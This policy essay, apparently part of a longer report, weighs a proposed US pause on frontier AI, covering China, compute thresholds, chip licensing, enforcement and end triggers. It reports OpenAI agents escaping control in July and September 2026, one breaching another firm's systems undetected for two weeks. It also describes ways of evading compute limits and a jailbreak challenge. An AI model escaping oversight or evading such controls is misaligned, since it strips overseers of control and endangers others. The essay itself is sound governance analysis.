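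Several industry leaders have said they would slow down if others did. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too. The next month, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" on similar terms. *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks labs may need to slow down as AI does more of the research and monitoring becomes less reliable.

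It is hard to know how seriously to take a lab's offer to pause if others do. If two labs would each most like both to pause but would hate to pause alone, they need only enough trust to stop together. If each would most like to carry on while the other pauses, both will break any agreement unless someone can punish them. A lab in the second situation has good reason to make the same offer as a lab in the first, because it doesn't have to do anything until somebody accepts.

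A law could impose the same halt on every American lab. OpenAI has moved some way towards this. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October, proposes "pacing the frontier" through joint action by the labs and government measures that change their incentives. The company promised detailed proposals later. "Pacing" could mean a halt or just somewhat longer tests between releases.

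### Competition with China

The most influential objection to a pause is that China would not observe it. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was ahead. Days later he told reporters that the country would not be "putting on brakes", and suggested that people who wanted it to slow down were trying to stop it because it was leading. He thinks fears about AI are overblown and has described international control as a "globalist scheme".

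Casar acknowledged to Roll Call that some in the technology industry make a narrower objection to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement first. This is a fair criticism of the bill's timing, because the pause would start immediately, while diplomats would still have to pursue the agreements. If the American lead were nine months and the new department took two years to set its rules, China could be well ahead by then.

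Supporters answer that winning is worthless if the winner cannot control what it has built. The dispute depends largely on whether a superintelligence would obey its makers. People who expect it to obey see a race for a weapon and want their own country to build it first, while those who expect it to escape control think both countries would lose, whichever built it. OpenAI's escaped agents are some evidence for the second view, though they were much weaker than a superintelligence and OpenAI did regain control of them.

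Supporters also argue that China could be persuaded. Sanders wanted Trump to discuss a ban with President Xi Jinping, who was visiting Washington the week the bill appeared. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". The two presidents agreed to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety. This is well short of a halt, but it is some evidence against the idea that talking to China is useless. Whether inspectors could detect cheating is a separate problem.

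### Lost benefits

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who had led AI teams at Google and Baidu, called the 2023 proposal "a terrible idea" when it appeared. He argued that better models would help in education and health care, and that the letter's signatories had given too little weight to those benefits. Casar, defending the 2026 bill, replies that it would not stop all AI and that he too hopes for medical breakthroughs. His reply addresses the benefits of existing tools but not the loss of any cure that only a more capable model could find.

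Supporters are not moved by this harm because they think the risk from superintelligence is far larger. Suppose a one-year pause delays treatments that would have saved 100,000 lives. With about eight billion people alive, the pause would save as many lives as it loses, on average, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by one in 80,000. Anyone who puts the danger from superintelligence at several per cent will think the pause well worthwhile.

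But the calculation assumes that the pause lowers the danger. If the pause mainly let a less careful developer take the lead, it could raise the risk by more than one in 80,000, and the treatments would be lost as well. Both sides are guessing at these probabilities, so the arithmetic shows how much the answer depends on the guesses but does not show who is right.

### Enforcement, resilience and reform

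Ng also saw no realistic way to stop every team unless governments stepped in, and he thought their halting technologies they did not understand would set a bad precedent. The 2023 letter had no means of enforcement apart from its appeal to governments. The 2026 bill provides for enforcement through prison sentences and a regulator, but neither applies beyond the country's borders, and a heavy penalty deters a company only if officials can tell what it is training.

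Other critics would rather prepare society for AI than hold the technology back. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued since 2025 that AI is a "normal technology", whose effects will arrive gradually because people and organisations take years to change how they work. They think limits on who may build powerful AI are hard to enforce and would concentrate power in a few companies. They give priority to reforming institutions and strengthening defences such as computer security, so that society can withstand AI that somebody misuses or fails to control.

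Sanders replies that the companies' leaders admit they are losing control, and that it is irresponsible to let them develop more advanced systems. Casar adds that no other industry sets safety limits according to its own tolerance for risk. Resilience and a pause are also compatible in principle, since a pause would give hospitals, banks and software companies more time to prepare.

Both sides can cite OpenAI's incidents. The July breach reached another company's systems and went unnoticed for nearly two weeks, which supports those who think developers are moving too fast. In September the alarm sounded within 15 minutes. OpenAI had improved its monitoring without a moratorium, though it had imposed a short halt of its own between the two incidents. But the faster alarm did not prevent the escape, and OpenAI admitted that it had based its safety argument on the assumption that the model could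 not reach the live internet.

### Polls and political money

Polls have found majorities in favour of pausing AI, by margins that vary with the question. In April 2023 YouGov told American adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the open letter because of "profound risks to society and humanity". When then asked about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, 69 per cent of respondents supported it. The research group Rethink Priorities worded its question differently that month and found 51 per cent in favour and 25 per cent against. YouGov's question described the supporters and their reasons but included no objections, which probably raised its figure.

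The Future of Life Institute published its own survey along with the 2025 statement. In it, 64 per cent of American adults said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 per cent wanted it developed as fast as possible. The 64 per cent combines support for a conditional halt with support for a permanent ban, and few people would choose an option whose wording first concedes that safety is unproven. Asking about a pause that China might not join would test support harder and better predict how people would react once a bill came to a vote.

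Most of the known political money concerns regulation rather than a pause. Leading the Future, a campaign group that favours light national rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. These are early commitments, not totals for the 2026 elections. Anthropic's donation is not funding for a moratorium, since a candidate who favours safety tests and transparency rules can still vote against Sanders and Casar's bill.

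## Which lessons carry over to frontier AI

Supporters of a pause on frontier AI often cite dangerous technologies that people chose not to build. Critics reply that none of these attracted as much money as AI or mattered as much to two rival powers. The critics are mostly right, but their objection weakens some lessons from the older cases more than others. For instance, rivalry largely determines how long a halt can last but has little to do with how to define what must stop.

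### Technologies that nobody built

Matthijs Maas, who studies the law and governance of AI, gives one list of technologies that people abandoned or delayed in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). Governments started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. A Soviet committee cancelled an early version of the internet. In England, investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

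Maas thinks people underestimate how often feasible technologies go unbuilt. People remember failed arms treaties but forget weapons that nobody built, and later generations assume those weapons would never have worked. This seems plausible, but few of his cases were moratoria, and several ended because of cost, infighting or error. They are good evidence that inventors don't build everything they could, but weaker evidence that governments can deliberately stop a technology.

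Some cases resemble AI more closely. Sweden was able to build nuclear weapons by the late 1950s but gave up the programme in 1968. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, although a 2010 law extending their operating lives had been expected to bring energy companies about €73 billion in extra profits. But Egan's count of planned American data centres comes to $4.73 trillion, more than fifty times those profits, though developers will not build them all. Swedish leaders also doubted that a small arsenal would deter anyone, whereas President Trump has said that whoever wins superintelligence wins.

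Maas concedes that restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop and earned nothing during development, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He found these features weak or absent in AI. Polls in favour of a pause suggest that the public has since become warier, but unlike bomb designers, AI companies can sell every intermediate version of their product.

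Nuclear weapons are the most popular comparison. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from it. Critics say that AI is software, that private companies lead its development, and that no event like Hiroshima has made the world agree on the danger. Hatz accepts these differences but finds the analogy still useful for supplying concepts such as deterrence, warning of mistakes, and making radical proposals easier to discuss.

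In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. According to one of the works Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected it because it looked like an attempt to preserve American dominance. China could see a halt to AI development in much the same way if it took effect while the United States was ahead.

### Scope: computing power or capability

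A lab needs to know whether a halt covers a training run before starting it. Drafters can set the limit by the computing power used in training or by what the finished system can do. A computing limit resembles the short list of viruses in the 2014 pause on gain-of-function research, which was easy to apply but missed other pathogens. The later rules, which a capability limit resembles, described dangerous results instead, and people argued about which experiments might produce them.

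The main advantage of a computing limit is that a lab can estimate in advance how much computing it will use. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, prefer it for this reason and because tests for dangerous abilities cannot detect dangers that nobody thought to test for. Supporters of such limits disagree on the number. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, of which only four set a figure. Their strict caps range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference.

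Any fixed computing threshold also goes out of date, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable systems with less computing. Suppose a system needs 10²⁶ operations today, and governments prohibit training runs of that size or larger. If the computing needed for the same capability falls threefold a year, the system will need about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations in one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two, and the prohibition will no longer cover it. The lower threshold in Sanders and Casar's bill, 10²⁵, would stop covering it after about two years and five weeks.

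The real rate may be much faster than threefold. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that it is between twofold and fiftyfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two to six times a year, citing an earlier study. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that wants an international halt, suggests the rate might be sixtyfold. The estimates vary so much partly because researchers often don't know how much computing power a company used, and because AI models soon score too close to the maximum on existing tests for those tests to compare models over many years.

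| Yearly fall in the computing needed | Operations needed after two years, starting from 10²⁶ | Time until the system passes under a limit of 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 years |
| Threefold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years |
| Tenfold | 10²⁴ | 1 year |
| Fiftyfold | 4 × 10²² | 7 months |

A cap might slow this erosion. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 came from two innovations that help more as training runs grow. In one comparison, a modern design needed about a sixth of the computing of an older one in a tiny training run, but only a twenty-sixth in a run thirty times as large. If nobody could train larger systems, some future gains of this kind would not appear. But the researchers' experiments were about 100,000 times smaller than the systems they drew conclusions about. Ho also thinks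 that better training data explains much of the progress, and a cap on computing would not stop people from improving their data.

Developers also differ in how efficiently they use computing power. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that some need up to 61 times as much as others to reach a given capability, so under the same limit on computing power, an efficient company would be able to build far more capable models than an inefficient one.

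The obvious remedy is to keep lowering the computing threshold. The European Commission can already update the one in the EU's AI Act without a new law. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel could use broad tests of ability to lower a limit whenever a system matched earlier ones with less computing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would also allow its limits to be adjusted. It would start monitoring at 10²² operations, which 16 high-end chips can perform in about a week.

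At that level a halt affects university groups and small companies as well as a few giants. It may also have to cover research. The draft treaty would restrict research that makes AI more capable, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explains that this is meant to fill the gap left by chip controls. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) thinks any halt longer than a few months would need some restrictions on research. Each widening of the halt's scope would affect more people with a good case for an exemption, as happened when the gain-of-function rules reached tuberculosis laboratories.

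A capability limit would not need lowering every year, because it refers to the danger itself. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers such limits possible, but notes that nobody can yet define capability levels that a determined developer could not get around. Such limits also take effect late, because a lab learns what a system can do only by training it. Deleting the system may not help by then, since nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that no copies remain.

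Critics of a pause would conclude that a computing limit either becomes useless within a few years or expands to cover much of computer science. Supporters would take the same figures as a reason to start with a low limit and let somebody revise it quickly. The gain-of-function cases support the critics on one point, that scientists resist a halt more the further it reaches into ordinary work. Those cases also support using a number as the first test, because the 2014 list caused far less confusion than what followed.

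### Authority: who could stop every developer

Berg's committee stopped recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 without any legal power, because the few scientists it asked were colleagues who shared its worries. There are also few leading AI developers, but they are competitors, and most of those who say they would pause would do so only if the others did.

A government can stop the developers in its own country, but what that achieves depends on how quickly foreign rivals catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents a model of this. In its main example, the follower is six months behind and at first gets about four-fifths of its progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less left to copy as it gets closer. A country that paused alone would therefore keep its lead for longer than critics of a pause might expect,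 but only for a year. These figures are illustrative assumptions, not measurements.

A longer halt would require several governments to act together. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, thinks the United States and China could form the core of an agreement and bring in their allies, since they lead both AI development and world politics. His argument also relies on the concentration of the chip industry. A handful of factories make virtually all the most advanced AI chips, using machines and memory from a few suppliers, and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a small cluster can run the finished model, so training is much easier to control than use.

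A seafarers' union used its control over a necessary input, labour, to end Britain's dumping of radioactive waste at sea. Chip makers control an input that frontier AI needs, but they profit from supplying it, so governments would probably have to compel them to stop.

Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of whom belongs to the campaign group PauseAI, describe what an international "pause button" on computing would need:

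- Chips that count their own operations and stop at a limit unless an authority renews their licence.
- A register of chip production, records of who owns each chip, and identity checks on customers who rent large amounts of computing.
- Export controls, production quotas, and a body with the power to set limits and punish violations.

Manufacturers might add a simple licensing system to existing chips through a software update within about a year, but a capable adversary could tamper with it or forge a licence. Tamper-proof hardware needs several more years of research. Another proposal would limit how many chips can work together, but researchers at Google DeepMind have trained models across separate sites with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips. A developer could also split a large training run into many small ones that each stay below the limit.

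AI chips would be harder for inspectors to find than nuclear material, because chips are not radioactive. Governments might also stockpile chips before a halt began, or refuse to open military data centres. Barnett answers that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections under the START nuclear treaties despite deep distrust. He suggests that if monitoring failed, countries could, as a last resort, switch off their chips and let rivals check that the power was off. This would also stop the useful work those chips were doing.

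Cheating would matter more in an AI moratorium than it did in the older cases. Japan and Norway went on killing whales after the 1982 moratorium, but other countries' restraint still saved whales. If one developer secretly built an uncontrollable superintelligence, everyone else's restraint would only have delayed it.

Supporters of a pause would conclude that governments should use the concentration of the chip industry while it lasts. Critics would point out that an authority able to renew or refuse licences could switch off anyone's computers, and that a future government might use this power for purposes other than safety. The pause-button proposal does not remove that danger. Under the proposal, the licensing body would publish its chip designs and include several governments, which would make abuse more visible but also give those governments something to disagree about.

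### Ending: a date, a standard or a decision

New York's halt on data centres has an end date, the whaling moratorium was to be reconsidered after a scientific review, and the Texas halt on permits lasted until the governor's office chose to end it. An AI halt could likewise end on a set date, when developers meet a safety standard, or when politicians decide to end it.

A moratorium of fixed length should provoke the least opposition at the start, because developers know what they stand to lose. It is also hard to lift early without openly breaking a promise. But it ends whether or not anyone has solved the problem. Finke adds that developers who expect no renewal can spend the last months preparing to expand, and that lobbyists know when to apply pressure.

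This problem is worse for AI because chip makers may keep producing chips during a halt. Gan assumes that available computing power doubles every six months even while training stops. Over a five-year halt it would double ten times, leaving developers with about a thousand times as much as when they stopped. Their first training run afterward could be a far larger jump than any before it. Computing power is unlikely to grow that fast if companies can't train larger models, but they would still want chips to run their existing ones.

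A safety standard suits the purpose of a risk-management moratorium better, but it provokes the strongest opposition from developers, who may suspect that they will never meet it. A halt on AI that depended on meeting such a standard could last for decades. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), which supports a halt, says that the necessary research could take that long. Developers would also have a strong incentive to satisfy the letter of the standard rather than its purpose. Finke describes a system that testers attacked for a total of 3,000 hours without any one of them getting harmful output in all ten test cases. When its makers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days, so a halt that ended after the first test would have ended too soon.

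A political decision is the easiest of the three to reverse under pressure. It leaves room for judgement, but whoever makes it can declare the work finished before it is, as the Texas case shows. Sanders and Casar's pause partly shares this weakness because its end depends on how the president staffs a new department.

International agreements usually do not set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Finke examined how eight sets of arms-control and environmental agreements end, and found no such conditions in any of them. Most instead have a clause that lets a single country leave. The United States used such a clause in 2002 to withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Russia, and North Korea used one to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, though many governments do not recognise its departure.

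For an AI agreement, Finke recommends a five-year halt, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for resuming development. If governments could not agree on those conditions in time, they could extend the halt by two years or end it. A country could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre.

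It matters whether the halt lapses or continues if governments cannot agree on an extension either. If it lapses, any country that wants to resume can end it by refusing every proposal. If it continues, one country could keep it in place for everyone, as it could have under an open-ended moratorium on gene drives. Developers will prefer the first rule and campaigners the second, and both sides are likely to consider the choice important.

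Rivals may also be unable to verify each other's compliance for five years. In Gan's model, a country that cheats can catch up in 12 months at the start of a pause but in less than six after two years, because it has more chips by then. The other country has less time to notice and respond, so it needs more inspections, which eventually cost more than the agreement is worth to one of the parties. In the main example, this happens after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to about 32 months, while doubling it means the agreement never works. Joint safety research would help, because it gives both countries more to lose.

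Gan uses the model to test Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project under which the United States and China would pause from 2035 to 2040. A pause that long would need much cheaper monitoring than the main example assumes, or a limit on how many chips each country accumulates. It is fair to call the model's exact month counts guesswork, but the older moratoria are no reason for reassurance. A country that cheated on an AI pause could get better at AI every month that the others complied, which was not true of countries that cheated on whaling.

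### Timing: stopping now or agreeing on a trigger

A halt adopted now would stop work whose dangers people still dispute. Governments could instead settle the terms in advance and stop development only if a defined event occurred. Barnett and Scher also separate preparing for a halt from carrying it out. They call the laws, institutions and technical controls needed for a halt an "Off Switch", and argue that even people who doubt that AI will escape human control should want one, because it would also help against terrorism and instability. They admit that it would be hard to build, that using it would delay the benefits of AI, and that it is not a complete strategy.

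None of the fourteen halts and proposals compared earlier had a trigger of this kind. The closest is the Antarctic mining moratorium, which governments adopted before anyone was mining there. That supports acting early, while few people have anything to lose. But the public often demands a halt only after something has gone wrong, as it did with gain-of-function research after Covid. Hatz describes a similar opportunity after the first atomic bombs, when governments seriously discussed ideas that would normally have seemed naive, but it was gone within a few years. An agreement with a trigger would let governments settle the terms before such a moment and apply them when it comes.

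Preparation also makes a moratorium easier to enforce. When Governor Abbott halted permits in Texas, the state's filing system kept approving them for a month. An order to halt AI training would work no better if officials did not know where the chips were.

An AI disaster might not leave time to respond. Researchers in 1974 could stop after the first warnings and find out how dangerous their experiments were. Barnett argues that AI has no clear "points of no return" because nobody knows, for example, how many untracked chips would be too many. Once someone releases a dangerous model, others can copy it anywhere because its files are small. A trigger therefore has to come well before the harm it is meant to prevent, for example when a model can do most of the work of AI researchers. Many people will still think nothing is wrong at that stage.

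Someone must also decide whether the trigger event has happened. If the trigger is a test result, the company that has to stop work will see it first. If it is an accident, the company may be slow to find out. In July 2026, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that its agents had escaped. Finke also worries that someone might deliberately cause incidents to prolong a halt, and someone could do the same to start one.

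The companies' pledges to stop under certain conditions had vague triggers. Each company judged for itself whether its conditions had arisen, so outsiders had no agreed way to settle whether Sanders was right to accuse the companies of ignoring their pledges. OpenAI's reason for slowing its Astra model was that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities. This suggests a stricter test, under which the developer must show that a system is safe. A treaty could use the same standard if it also named an outside body to apply it.

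Barnett recommends several steps that would require fairly little now and keep a later halt possible. Governments could require new chips to report their location, steer small customers towards renting computing power rather than buying chips, and make developers report dangerous capabilities and accidents. The United States and China could exchange information about their largest data centres, which would go further than their presidents' general promise in September to share information.

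Some critics of a pause could accept these measures, because they don't stop anyone's research and would help to catch smugglers and enforce ordinary safety rules. Others would see them as the first step toward a ban, with some justification, since Barnett and Scher say they hope the Off Switch leads to a halt. Supporters would also be divided, because those who expect dangerous systems within a year or two see little value in a trigger that governments might spend five years negotiating.
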